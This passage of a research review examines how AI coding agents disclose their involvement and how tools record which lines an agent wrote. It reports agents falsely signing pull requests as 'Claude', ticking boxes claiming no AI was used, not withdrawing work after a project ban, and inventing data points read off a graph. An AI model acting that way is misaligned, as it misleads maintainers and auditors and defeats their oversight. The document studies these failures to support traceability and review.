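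For disclosure rules, the judge checks whether the agent named the vendor of the model that was running. "deepseek-v4-pro" passes for a DeepSeek model. But some runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, produced pull requests signed "Claude" or "Anthropic Claude", and Yang and colleagues count these as violations. A test that only checked that a disclosure existed would have passed them. The false name also misleads anyone who later searches the history for one vendor's patches.

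Some agents made a cruder false statement. They ticked a box in the project's template to confirm that no AI had been used.

The vendor test is stricter than many of the policies, which are more often about how a contributor used AI than which product they used. The Linux kernel's short form, "Assisted-by: LLM", omits the vendor, so a contributor can't name the wrong one. If a project wants the vendor named, Yang and colleagues recommend that the tool insert the name, because the tool has access to the identity of the model it is running and the model may not.

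### Disclosure rates

| Agent | Unaided | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback | Runs corrected by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% (7 of 30) | 14% (4 of 29) | 20% (6 of 30) | 81% | 17 of 23 |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% (5 of 30) | 31% (9 of 29) | 60% (18 of 30) | 55% | 11 of 25 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 40% (12 of 30) | 60% (18 of 30) | 77% (23 of 30) | 96% | 18 of 19 |
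| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 37% (11 of 30) | 37% (11 of 30) | 77% (23 of 30) | 97% | 18 of 19 |

Without help, the agents disclosed their involvement correctly in 17% to 40% of runs. Feedback raised this to between 55% and 97%, including the runs that were compliant from the start. The agents corrected 44% to 95% of the runs that had broken the rule and received feedback.

Reminders, quotations of the rule and feedback had much less consistent effects than Yang and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that these lift disclosure to "77–97%". The general reminder had no effect on Sonnet 4.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not improve even with the rule quoted in its instructions. GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% after feedback because it often named the wrong vendor in its disclosure.

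The difference between DeepSeek's 20% and 81% is the most useful result for anyone who writes such rules. Both the quotation and the feedback contained the clause, but the quotation was part of a file loaded at the start, while the feedback arrived after the work was done and specified one correction. A team could produce similar feedback with an automatic check, although a real check will sometimes be wrong, whereas the benchmark's messages always identified the violation correctly.

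Each rate comes from about 30 runs, so a single run changes it by more than three percentage points. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 59% for GPT-5.5's unaided rate of 40%, and about 6% to 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex's 17%. These intervals overlap, so the figures are too imprecise to rank the models reliably. But Sonnet's rise from 11 to 23 disclosures on the same 30 issues is too large to dismiss as noise. The rates apply only to the versions tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the other three models were available by July, and the vendors have since released newer ones.

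### Agents rarely open the policy file

The session logs are strong evidence that unaided compliance is low because agents never see the rules, rather than because they read and disregard them. Yang and colleagues looked at 347 unaided runs, covering all four rule types, in which the rule was not already in an automatically loaded file. The agents opened the file with the relevant rule in 12 of them, or 3.5%. In 242 of the 248 violations in unaided runs, the agent never opened that file.

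Most of the correct unaided disclosures were therefore not responses to the rule either. Some agents tend to mention AI help anyway, or the template prompted them to.

Six violations came from agents that had opened the file containing the rule, so reading it did not guarantee compliance. The obvious first step for a project is still to move its disclosure rule into AGENTS.md or whatever file the tool loads automatically, because three of the four agents disclosed more often when the rule was there.

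### Whether the layout of the rule file matters

Teams that put their rules in such a file often worry about its layout, so they keep it short or move the important rule to the top. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested these habits in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, most of them using Sonnet 4.6. The rule file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with a small piece of trace metadata, the comment `// @tracked`, and explained that an internal code-audit system required it. A program then checked each function for the comment. In sessions without the instruction, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment.

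McMillan varied four features of the instructions:

- the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines
- the position of the rule, from the second line to the last
- the number of instruction files
- the presence of a contradictory rule in another file, which banned such comments inside functions

File length, rule position, contradiction and the number of files had no detectable effect on compliance. Compliance was 60.0% in the shortest file and 64.0% in the longest. It was 67.7% with the rule at the top and 61.8% with the rule at the bottom, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that length and contradiction make no difference is fairly strong within the tested range. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about six percentage points.

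The coding task mattered much more. Agents marked 84.4% of the functions they wrote when building a button component, but only 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. With the same rule file, Opus 4.6 marked 54.9% of its functions and Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7%, though Sonnet's rate fell to 56.7% in a larger repository.

McMillan also found that compliance declined within a session, which is the result Cai and colleagues cite. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance (the ratio of marked to unmarked functions) by 5.6% on average, so an agent that started at 70% compliance would be at about 57% ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern only when he examined the data, so it needs independent confirmation. The decline also varied by task. It was steep when agents built an analytics page, but when they added a login system, compliance dipped and then recovered. In sessions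 with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function.

About two thirds of the sessions under the rule had at least one unmarked function. An auditor who searched for the comment would therefore find only part of the agent's work. If she assumed that humans wrote every unmarked function, she would misattribute roughly a third of the agent's functions. A commit trailer should be easier to supply because the agent needs only one per commit, though it comes late in the session.

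### Following many rules at once

Real instructions contain many rules, and an agent can follow most of them and still break the one an auditor needs. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 358 repository tasks with 2,836 constraints, about eight per task. The request itself contained the constraints, so the agents did not have to search for them. A typical request was for a bug fix, with conditions such as a limit on the number of changed files, a test to run first and a format for the final report.

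A language model generated the constraints from a catalogue based on real developers' instructions. Five engineers reviewed the constraints for 50 tasks and judged 94% of them feasible and 96% realistic. Zhu and colleagues evaluated 19 pairings of a model with an open-source agent tool, either OpenCode or Cline.

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every item on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. The checklists also include items on how constraints relate to each other, such as whether the agent did two things in the required order. All-or-nothing scoring is somewhat harsh because some tasks deliberately include two conflicting constraints with a stated priority, and an agent that rightly gives up the less important one still fails the full checklist.

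Reporting was the weakest category, averaging 41.0% across 14 combinations. Workflow, which includes commit rules, was the next weakest at 50.1%. Both figures need some explanation before they can be used as evidence about traceability.

The appendices list 202 commit constraints among the 512 in the workflow category. Of these 202, 127 require checks such as tests before a commit, 54 concern how to divide the work into commits, and 21 set the format of the message. Zhu and colleagues do not give a separate compliance rate for the commit constraints. Many of the other workflow constraints concern the order of steps, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and may be harder or easier to follow than the commit rules. The judge's instructions treat some commit rules as conditional, so an agent that never commits passes a rule that any commit must cover one logical change.

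Of the 231 reporting constraints, 128 concern the language or tone of the report, such as a request to answer in Chinese or avoid emojis. Only 53 require command output as evidence, and 45 require references to files and lines. The 41.0% therefore does not measure how often agents report their work honestly. It may also be too high, because when the judge disagreed with human reviewers, it had often accepted a report that gave only part of the required information or credited an agent for mentioning a constraint without acting on it.

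Agents were particularly weak on rules about order, meeting 46.7% of the items that required one step to come before another, compared with 58.1% of those that required several things together in any order. Many traceability rules depend on order. For example, a test run before a commit is evidence about that commit, and a specification has to be written before the code to guide it.

Zhu and colleagues also had a language model classify the failures. It attributed 38.2% to constraints the agent showed no sign of having noticed. That is only an interpretation of the logs, but it suggests that giving an agent a rule does not ensure that the agent will take it into account.

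### Adding a trailer and leaving history alone

In RepoComplianceBench, compliance depended less on the choice of model than on whether a rule required the agent to add a step to its work, as disclosure and verification rules do, or to stop, as refusal and handoff rules do.

Without help, agents ran the checks in 4% (GPT-5.3-Codex) to 92% (GPT-5.5) of runs. A reminder or quotation hardly changed these rates, but after feedback every agent reached at least 90%. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in all 27 runs in which it received feedback.

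No agent declined a banned contribution unaided. With the ban quoted in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents in none. When a message cited the ban and asked the agents to withdraw the finished work, they did so in 13 of 117 runs overall. Handoff rules were just as ineffective. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro corrected itself after feedback, in 3 of 9 runs, but the true rates could be quite different because there were so few cases.

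Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. They add that more capable models resist more, but in their direct comparison GPT-5.5 withdrew in 0 of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, a difference too small to support the claim. The strict scoring of refusals is also open to question, because the task told the agent to fix a bug, and a pull request prepared in a sandbox has not yet reached the project. An agent could reasonably finish the patch, tell the user about the ban, and let her decide whether to submit it.

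Many traceability rules either require an extra step, such as adding a trailer with the ticket number, or forbid an action, such as rewriting history. RepoComplianceBench didn't test either example, so any conclusion about them is an inference. The disclosure results are a fairly close guide for the trailer. Agents will probably leave it out often, and will usually add it when something points out the omission.

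The refusal results are a poorer guide to the ban on rewriting history, because an agent can nearly always complete a task without a rebase or a force push, whereas a ban on AI contributions rules out the whole task. ANCHOR gives some reason for optimism, since local prohibitions were among its better-followed constraints, with averages of 66.6% for limits on what the agent may change and 68.7% for security rules. The security category includes bans on destructive commands such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard work, but it has only 49 constraints. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents often satisfy such rules just by acting cautiously.

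The danger is greater when rewriting history looks like the quickest way to finish. A server may reject a push because someone else has updated the branch, or a user may ask for a tidier series of commits. The rule then gets in the way of completing the task, as the refusal rules did.

The two rules can also conflict. Suppose an agent pushes a commit without its ticket number and then gets an automatic request to add the missing trailer. The usual fix is to amend the commit and force-push the branch, but that breaks the rule on history. If the check runs before the push, the agent can amend the commit without affecting anyone else's copy.

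A forbidden action such as a force push is also harder to fix than a missing ticket number, because the old commits survive only if a person or a server has kept them.

### A course that required both

A university course in Latin America required students to follow both kinds of rule in autumn 2026. Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, examined the repositories of 18 pairs of students, who had one week to build an application with coding agents. Every part of the system needed a written specification, committed before its code. Students had to save the raw record of every agent session, and they were not allowed to rewrite the Git history. Each commit had to end with two trailers, for example:

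```
Agent: claude-code/claude-sonnet-5-5
Spec: 2026-09-30-booking.md
```

The first gives the tool and model, or "none" for handwritten code, and the second gives the specification the commit implements. The assignment counted for 30% of the grade, and students knew the record was part of it, so they had a stronger incentive to keep the record than most contributors do.

Teams followed the disclosure rules unevenly. In the median project, 69% of commits had both trailers, and three projects had no commit with both. Three teams saved no sessions, and four saved only one. Of the 795 commits attributed to an agent, 48% fell within two hours of a recorded session, so about half of the agents' commits probably have no transcript. In one project, Codex made every commit under its own name, and the commit history does not show which student was directing it.

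These figures reflect the behavior of both students and agents, since some students may never have told their agent about the trailer rule. Pinto and colleagues suggest putting the rule in AGENTS.md next time and having an automatic check reject commits that lack a specification.

In the median project, 79% of added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. The share across all projects was only 39%, but that total is misleading. The assignment required 100,000 lines of code, and the three teams that reached the target did so with generated filler. Their projects account for 69% of all the code delivered.

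The same three projects show that a well-formed trailer proves little. One team would have passed a check for the presence of trailers because it put both on every commit, but 63 of its commits were marked "Spec: none", and only 2% of its lines could be traced to a specification. Another team would also have passed, with trailers that linked all of its added lines to specifications, but 99.5% of the delivered code was filler that the application never used.

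The declarations about human work were also doubtful. Students could add "+ manual" to the agent's name when they had edited its code. Of the fifteen surveyed students whose own commits declared an origin, eleven never declared any handwritten or edited code, yet these eleven credited themselves with a median of 20% of the code. Some may have been counting their ideas rather than their typing, but someone reading the commit history would conclude that they had written none of the code.

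The third team with filler also broke the rule against rewriting history. On the day of the deadline, one of its students asked the agent for specifications that would appear to date from the first day of the project. That afternoon the team created a backup branch, force-pushed twice and deleted the backup. The delivered history had 75 commits. Of these, 22 added specifications, and three of those 22 were dated before the repository existed. GitHub's activity record, which the team could not edit, listed both force pushes. Pinto and colleagues used it to recover the original history, which had 39 commits and no specifications.

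## Agent Trace and git-ai: recording which lines an agent wrote

The "+ manual" entries in Pinto and colleagues' course could not show which lines of a commit a student had edited. The refund example has the same problem. In the commit that adds the check, the agent writes lines 42 to 49 of `refunds.py`. The developer then types lines 50 to 52, which write an entry to the shop's audit log, and commits everything together.

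Git's `blame` command lists the commit that last changed each line of a file and that commit's author. For all eleven lines, it lists the same commit and the developer's name. A trailer with the session identifier also applies to the whole commit. If the audit entry later proves wrong, a reader who relies on the trailer will search session 7f3c for the cause and find nothing. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, cites this limit of `git blame` as a reason to look into Agent Trace, a proposed standard for recording where individual lines came from.

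### The fields of an Agent Trace record

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a data format and leaves writing and reading the records to other tools. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 as a request for comments in January 2026, and that was still the version on the specification's website in late November. Each record is a block of JSON, a text format made of named fields. Each record groups line ranges by conversation, because one conversation with an agent often produces several separate stretches of code.

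| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | Yes | Version of the format, a unique identifier for the record, time of recording |
| `vcs` | No | The version-control system and the revision, which for Git is the full commit hash |
| `tool` | No | Name and version of the tool that wrote the record |
| `path` | Yes | The file, relative to the top of the repository |
| `url` | No | Address of the conversation that produced the lines |
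| `contributor` | No | `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, and optionally the model |
| `start_line`, `end_line` | Yes | The range of lines |
| `content_hash` | No | A hash of the text in the range |
| `related`, `metadata` | No | Links to a session or prompt; any extra data a vendor wants to add |

`mixed` covers AI output that a person has edited and human code that an AI has edited. A contributor normally applies to a whole conversation, but a range can override it, for example when one agent hands over to another.

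A record for the refund commit could look like this, with the long identifiers shortened and a description in place of the web address:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "3b0c6f0e-...",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T14:30:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "c41d9e..." },
  "tool": { "name": "claude-code" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/refunds.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(address of session 7f3c)",
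      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5"
      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 42,
        "end_line": 49,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5d1c07ae"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The developer's three lines are absent. A tool could list them as `human`, but the format does not require it.

Line numbers refer to the file as it was at the recorded revision. If later commits have moved line 44 to line 60, a reader runs `git blame` on line 60 to find the commit that last changed it. `git blame` can also show the line's number in that commit, 44. The reader then looks up the record for that commit and file and checks which range contains line 44.

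The lookup fails if the record has no revision, but the revision is optional. The specification's example of a minimal valid record attributes lines 1 to 50 of a file to an AI and gives no revision, model or conversation. A team that wants usable records therefore has to require fields that the format leaves optional. The draft's schema also accepts only version numbers with two parts, such as "0.1", while all its examples use "0.1.0", so a strict checker would reject the examples.

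A record that includes a Git revision cannot be part of the commit it describes, because adding it would change the commit's hash. The record has to be stored elsewhere, and Cursor allows any location, including local files, Git notes or a database.

The content hash helps find code that has moved within a file or to another file, but not code that has been edited, because changing a single character produces a different hash. The example value comes from MurmurHash, which is fast but, unlike signatures, doesn't protect against deliberate forgery.

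The format is not meant to cover legal ownership and copyright, the training data behind the AI's output, code quality, or user interface design. A record could still be evidence in a copyright argument of the kind LPAR raised over the kernel, but it does not settle who owns the code.

The record also links to the conversation instead of storing it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a statement of support from the company behind the coding agent Devin, explains that conversations can be too long to store in the record and that a link helps keep personal data out of it. The team then depends on whoever hosts the conversation. If the vendor deletes it, or the team changes vendors and loses access, the record still identifies the agent's lines, but the team can no longer use it to find the reasons for them.

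### How git-ai captures the lines

The most developed tool for collecting such data is git-ai, an open-source extension to Git. Git AI, the project behind it, now describes itself on its website as part of OpenAI. The tool installs hooks in the coding agents on a developer's machine, and these work as follows:

1. Just before the agent edits a file, a hook saves a checkpoint. Anything that has changed since the previous checkpoint counts as the developer's work.
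2. Just after the edit, a second hook saves another checkpoint and marks the new changes as the agent's, with the session and model.
3. When the developer commits, git-ai combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges and attaches it to the commit as a Git note.
4. When she pushes or fetches, git-ai synchronises the notes with the server.

For the refund commit, the note would begin like this:

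```
src/refunds.py
  7f3c 42-49
```

Below the line ranges, the note describes each session. The example in the README for Git AI's *git-ai* includes the agent, the model, the human author, the number of agent lines a person later overrode, and a link to the transcript. The transcript stays outside Git, either on the developer's machine or in a separate store. The `git-ai blame` command works like `git blame` but shows the agent's name instead of the developer's on lines that the notes attribute to an agent.

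This method has an advantage over the disclosure rules that Yang and colleagues tested, because it does not depend on the model following an instruction. It also follows their advice that the tool should supply the model's name. The tool can still record the wrong name. Git AI's *Changelog* lists a fix for Copilot sessions in VS Code that had reported the wrong model after a change in Copilot.

Git AI relies only on what the agents' hooks report and does not try to detect AI-written code from its style. This avoids false accusations based on a guess, but the default in step 1 causes other errors. If a developer pastes a function from a chatbot in her browser, no hook runs, and the next checkpoint attributes the function to her. Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations* page, which dates from when the tool supported only three agents, also lists tab completions as untracked. Conversely, if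 she types in a file while the agent is running a long command that changes it, her lines could fall between the two checkpoints and be attributed to the agent.

### Tracybot's snapshots and prompts

Tracybot, a research tool from Gothenburg, records more of the conversation. Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracybot* that a link to a whole session is too broad, because the session may cover many unrelated tasks. They argue that a link to one prompt is often too narrow, because a developer may discuss a design over several messages and then type only "go ahead". Tracybot therefore groups the final prompt with the planning prompts before it into a Tasklet. With OpenCode, it identifies planning prompts by the agent's mode. With Claude Code and Codex, it uses a rougher rule and includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files.

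The tool is a VS Code extension. It saves the developer's version of the files just before each agent edit and the agent's version just after, as hidden commits that never appear in the normal branch history. When the developer commits, a hook drops the snapshots of files that are not part of the commit, so abandoned experiments stay on her machine. A Git note links the remaining snapshots to the new commit. Colleagues who pull the branch can click an agent-written line and read the full prompts and replies.

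The extension compares versions of each changed block to decide whether a human edit is large enough to change the attribution. It scores the similarity of the old and new text from 0 to 1 using BLEU, a metric from machine translation. The block stays attributed to the agent if the score is above 0.75 and is attributed to the developer if it is below. Teams can adjust the threshold.

### One line through an edit, a rebase and a squash merge

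Take line 44 of the refund function, as the agent wrote it:

```python
if amount > 500 and not second_approver:
```

The shop stores amounts in cents, so this check would require a second approver for any refund over five euros. The developer notices the mistake and changes 500 to 50000 before committing.

Under Agent Trace's definitions, the line is now `mixed`, and a precise tool would record it as a separate range with that label. git-ai attributes the line to the developer, so the range in the note splits into 42–43 and 45–49, and the session details include a count of one overridden line.

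Tracybot's attribution depends on the surrounding text. BLEU counts the single tokens and the runs of two, three and four neighbouring tokens that the two versions share. If line 44 is the whole changed block, it has eight tokens, counting the colon. The versions share 7 of 8 single tokens, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 quadruples. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.5, so Tracybot records the developer as the author. In a changed block of twenty tokens, the same correction would score about 0.86 and the agent would remain the author. (Both figures assume the standard formula and no repeated phrases, and Tracybot may split code into tokens differently.) The score measures only textual similarity, so it doesn't reflect that the new number changes what the program does, and renaming variables throughout could lower it a lot without changing the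 program's behaviour.

The developer then rebases her branch, and every commit gets a new hash. An Agent Trace record that nobody updates still has the old hash. `git blame` returns a new hash that has no record, and only a search by content hash could reconnect the code to its record. Cursor has not defined how to handle this and expects implementations to try different solutions. Jujutsu, another version-control system, avoids the broken link by giving each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase. But a developer can edit a change without altering its identifier, and the recorded line numbers may then be out of date.

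git-ai handles the rebase by writing new notes. It saves the attributions from the old branch, goes through the new commits in order, and matches the text of each change to its original author, even if the rebase has split or reordered the code. As Git AI describes it, a line that the developer adjusted while resolving a conflict can still be matched to the agent. The new note normally arrives within a tenth of a second. Tracybot has a hook for rebased and amended commits that merges the snapshot chains and attaches a new note.

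Finally, the team merges the pull request with the "Squash and merge" button on its hosting platform. The platform creates the new commit on its own server, where git-ai does not run. If the developer had squashed the commits on her own machine, git-ai would have merged their notes, but here it can preserve the attribution only if the team has set up an automatic job for it or bought the Teams version. Albu and colleagues do not describe a way for Tracybot to handle such merges, and the developer's local hooks do not run on the server.

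| Event | Agent Trace record alone | git-ai | Tracybot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer corrects line 44 | `mixed`, if the tool labels it so | Moves to the developer | Depends on the size of the changed block |
| Local rebase | Old hash; unchanged text may be found by content hash | Rebuilds the note | A hook attaches a new note |
| Squash merge on the platform | Old hash, as above | Lost without an extra job or the Teams version | No mechanism described |

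A team that squashes every pull request this way and installs git-ai only on its developers' machines may therefore lose most of its attributions at the merge. `git-ai blame` finds no note for the squashed commit and can't attribute lines 42 to 49 to an agent, so the agent's code looks like a person wrote it.

The team can repair this later as long as the original commits still exist. According to Git AI, the hosting platform provides the old and new hashes and the branch name when it merges, which is all the tool needs to rebuild the note. Repair is harder after a file is renamed. The project's documentation still lists `git mv`, which moves or renames a file, as a known gap, along with commands that rewrite a whole repository's history.

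### Evidence on accuracy

Git AI calls its attribution "the most accurate, explicit attribution possible". There seems to be no published measurement to support this. To test it well, researchers would need an independent record of where every line came from, such as a screen recording of the coding sessions. They would then compare that record with Git AI's notes after a realistic mix of edits, rebases and merges.

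The best available evidence is Git AI's own list of fixed bugs. In 2026, Copilot, Codex and Cursor each changed the names or format of their editing tools, and Git AI reports that each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until an update. Rebases with conflicts dropped notes, and some rebases attached notes to unrelated commits. Squash merges and contributions from forks lost notes or attributed lines to the wrong source. Some teams lost attributions when their machines were under heavy load. The project then rewrote the code that preserves attributions when Git history changes. An automated test now runs random sequences of these Git operations to catch new bugs.

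The tool's bug list shows which errors to expect, and in most of them an agent's lines are attributed to a human or to no one. The list is candid, and its length doesn't show that the tool is worse than others with shorter lists. An update fixes the tool but doesn't necessarily correct the notes it wrote before.

Albu and colleagues showed 24 people screenshots of five situations and asked whether they agreed with the attribution Tracybot displayed. More than 83% agreed in four of the five. This suggests that the 0.75 threshold gives results that look sensible, but it does not establish that the attributions were accurate. The respondents also judged prepared examples without using the tool, and most had two years of professional experience or less. Participants objected that a choice between human and agent was too simple for code that a model wrote and a person changed. Agent Trace's `mixed`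 label would cover such cases, though it does not show how much each contributed.

### Recording why a line changed

Attribution alone does not explain why the agent wrote a line. TraceCoder, a research prototype from the Florida Institute of Technology, automatically records one kind of reason, the failed test that led to a change. One model writes a small program, the same or another model writes tests for it, and the system runs up to six rounds of repairs. Each time a repair changes a piece of code, the system stores the failed test, its output and the model's explanation in a database next to the code. In one illustrative example, a check for negative numbers is traced to the test that first tried a negative number.

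In the first experiment reported in *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026), this history took up 557% as much space as the code. The paper attributes this to the long diagnoses written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. It gives a figure of 22–28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but without detailed results. Both models are now old.

The databases were small in absolute terms, averaging 46.8 KB, and even those with no recorded changes took up 36 KB. But the tasks were single-file Python exercises, such as converting Roman numerals. In a second experiment with other models, one database reached 5.7 MB, about a hundred times the average, and Alssadi and colleagues excluded it from the average as an anomaly. The history may therefore not stay small in a large codebase.

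The experiments also showed that a complete record can preserve a mistake. In several runs, the tests were wrong because the model had given an incorrect expected result. The database would then accurately link a piece of code to the test that changed it, even though the faulty test was a bad reason for the change.

### Lore: reasons in the commit message

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes to store less and choose it more carefully. When an agent finishes a change, it already has the relevant constraints and discarded options in its working context, and Lore asks it to write them into the commit message as trailers. In the refund example, the agent could write:

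```
Require a second approver for refunds over 500 euros

Constraint: Refund amounts are stored in cents
Rejected: Check only in the web form | other systems issue refunds too
Directive: Keep the audit log entry when changing this function
Not-tested: Refunds from the nightly batch job
```

Other trailers cover the author's confidence, how far the effects might spread, how easily the change can be undone, the tests run and related commits. All are optional. Before the next agent edits the refund function, it can read the trailers of earlier commits that touched the file, learn that the web form was not enough, and leave the audit log entry alone.

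Stetsenko contrasts this with git-ai, which links to the full transcript. A transcript of one feature can run to thousands of tokens, while a dozen trailers fit far more easily in an agent's limited context. Trailers also need no hosting and survive a rebase, whereas a note can stay on the old commit. But a squash can drop trailers, as happened in the first refund variant. Stetsenko's claim that the knowledge is "permanently and immutably bound" to the code is therefore too strong.

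Lore's main weakness is that the agent writes the trailers about its own work. It might leave out an option that the developer rejected, or give a tidy reason that played no part in the session. Stetsenko concedes that developers may approve poor entries without reading them and that the format does not solve the problem of trust. Keeping the transcript alongside the trailers would let a reader check the agent's account. Lore also does not identify agent-written lines, so it cannot replace attribution.

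Nobody has yet tested whether Lore helps. Stetsenko suggests having two teams work on the same project for six months, one using Lore and the other using conventional commit messages, and comparing how often their agents succeed and how often the agents propose ideas someone has already rejected. With only one team on each side, it would be hard to separate Lore's effect from ordinary differences between the teams.

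Tracybot lets a developer export a Tasklet as a partly completed decision record. The tool fills in the prompts, the options the agent offered and the option the developer chose, and the developer writes the reasons and consequences. This takes the developer more work than Lore does, but the stated reasons are the developer's own.

### Which tools write these records now

Albu and colleagues compared the tools that linked code to prompts as of October 2026:

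| Tool | What an AI-written line links to | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| git-ai | Agent session | Many agents and editors |
| Cursor Blame | Agent session | Cursor only, on the Enterprise plan |
| PromptTrace | A single prompt | VS Code |
| Tracybot | Planning and build prompts | VS Code, with OpenCode, Claude Code or Codex |

The entry for git-ai is somewhat out of date, because Git AI reports that newer versions link each line to the tool call that produced it. The tool also covers the most agents. In June 2026, its documentation listed twelve that run on a developer's machine, including Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot and Codex, and four that run on a vendor's servers.

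It is less clear how many tools write records in the Agent Trace format. In January, Cognition named Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, git-ai, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode among its supporters. In April, Thoughtworks saw "early signals of adoption" in the agents Cline and OpenCode and counted git-ai as an implementation. But git-ai's documentation describes notes in its own standard, `authorship/3.0.0`, which holds much the same information in a different layout. A program that reads only Agent Trace would need a converter to use them. Cursor also provides sample code that writes Agent Trace records for Cursor or Claude Code, but a team would have to adapt and install it.

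When only some developers use git-ai, an unmarked line could have come from a person or an agent. If agents write 80% of everyone's code on a team, but only six of ten developers have installed git-ai, the tool marks 48 of every 100 lines as AI-written. Of the 52 unmarked lines, 32 (about 62%) also came from an agent. A manager who reported that 48% of the team's code is AI-written would be well below the true share of 80%, even if git-ai made no mistakes on the six machines where it runs.

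A reader can avoid part of this error by checking whether the commit has a note. git-ai also writes notes for commits that contain only human work, so a missing note means that git-ai did not record the commit or that the note was lost. If a note exists but does not list a line, that is better evidence that a person wrote the line, subject to the gaps described above. Git AI found that in very large repositories with about a thousand commits an hour, developers' updates to the shared notes can collide and some notes never reach the server. It now offers a separate database for such cases.

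A correct attribution does not show that the code is correct. The record for the agent's original line 44 would have been perfect, even though the line had a serious bug. But the record can direct reviewers' attention. Albu and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which practitioners reviewed code differently when it carried an AI label, and some used the prompt as a guide. Line-level records also allow the search by model that Gilbert wanted for the kernel, although it will miss any code the tools did not mark.

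Companies can use the same data to judge developers. Cognition presents management dashboards as one benefit of Agent Trace, and some participants in Tracybot's survey warned that companies could misuse such records to monitor developers. Git AI partly addresses this concern by letting only the person who created a session read its raw transcript on the company's platform. Developers who expect a high or low AI share to count against them can easily change that share by switching off the hooks or pasting in the agent's code by hand.

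## Nuclear engineering software: keeping agent session logs under a quality standard

A link from a line of code to an agent session is useful only while somebody keeps the session's transcript. In spring 2026, developers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research laboratory, committed their agents' transcripts to the same repository as their code. Their program, TMAP8, simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. The laboratory's *Tritium Migration Analysis Program (TMAP8)* (2024) calls it the first open-source tritium model to meet NQA-1, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality standard for nuclear facilities.

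*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the TMAP8 team used coding agents under the NQA-1 standard. Fusion software does not have to comply with NQA-1, but TMAP8 does. By the paper's count, the standard has around 150 requirements for software, with stricter controls for programs on which safety depends. The requirements mostly concern the development process. Developers must be qualified, follow documented procedures and be able to trace the program's objectives to its documentation and tests. The team used agents to write two validation cases, which compare the program's output with published experiments.

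### What the standard and the plan require

The laboratory applies NQA-1 through quality plan PLN-4005, which covers TMAP8 and MOOSE, the simulation framework it is built on. Under the plan, the contributor is responsible for the content of a change, and an independent reviewer decides what happens to it. NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. To satisfy the documentation clauses, the team links each change to an issue that gives its purpose, design rationale and expected effect.

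| Practice for AI-assisted changes | NQA-1 clause | Section of PLN-4005 |
|---|---|---|
| The human developer is the author and fully accountable | Part I, R3-401 | 9.4.1 |
| An independent person reviews the change | SP 2.7-402.1 | 6.2.1, 9.4.1 |
| Commits link to an issue | SP 2.7-401 | 9.8.2.1 |
| Commits state the degree and nature of AI involvement | SP 2.7-203.2(c) | 9.8.2.1 |
| The repository contains the session logs | SP 2.7-402.1, SP 2.7-404.3 | 5.3 |
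| The project rejects changes that fail validation or lack the required records | SP 2.7-202 | 9.4.1, 9.8.2.4 |

This matching of practices to clauses is the team's own interpretation. The edition of NQA-1 they cite dates from 2017, before coding agents existed. In the table, they also cite the clause on independent verification as a basis for keeping session logs. A log can help a verifier, but the clause, as Bhave and colleagues describe it, requires a second person. Outside readers cannot check the right-hand column because the laboratory gives only authorised users access to the plan.

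### Why the developer counts as the author

Bhave and colleagues treat the person who directs the agent as the author of the change, however much of the code the agent wrote. They base this on the rule that someone other than the author must verify a change. If the agent counted as the author, the developer who prompted it could verify the change herself, without a second person. The team does not accept an agent as the verifier, even one set up to look for faults in the first agent's work.

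The Linux kernel has a similar rule for a different reason, since only a person can certify the right to submit code. Apache Software Foundation guidance also requires a named person to approve an agent's output. It warns that a project that merges the output unread "has the wording but not the substance".

In both validation cases, the agent made plausible-looking errors. In the first, it had to implement a published model of how tritium leaves an irradiated ceramic. The publication was ambiguous about one term, which describes the release of trapped tritium as heat repairs the defects that hold it. The agent left the term out, and the simulation overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. In the second, the developer asked the agent to read data points off a published graph. It skipped some points and made up others without expressing any doubt, so someone eventually had to read the graph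 by hand.

Human review and extensive testing found the missing term, which automated checks alone had not caught. Bhave and colleagues do not separate the developer's own review from the independent reviewer's, so the episode supports human review in general more than it supports the rule about a second person. Agents also give reviewers more to do. A validation case that had once taken an experienced contributor four to five days took about six hours with an agent, although this was not a controlled comparison.

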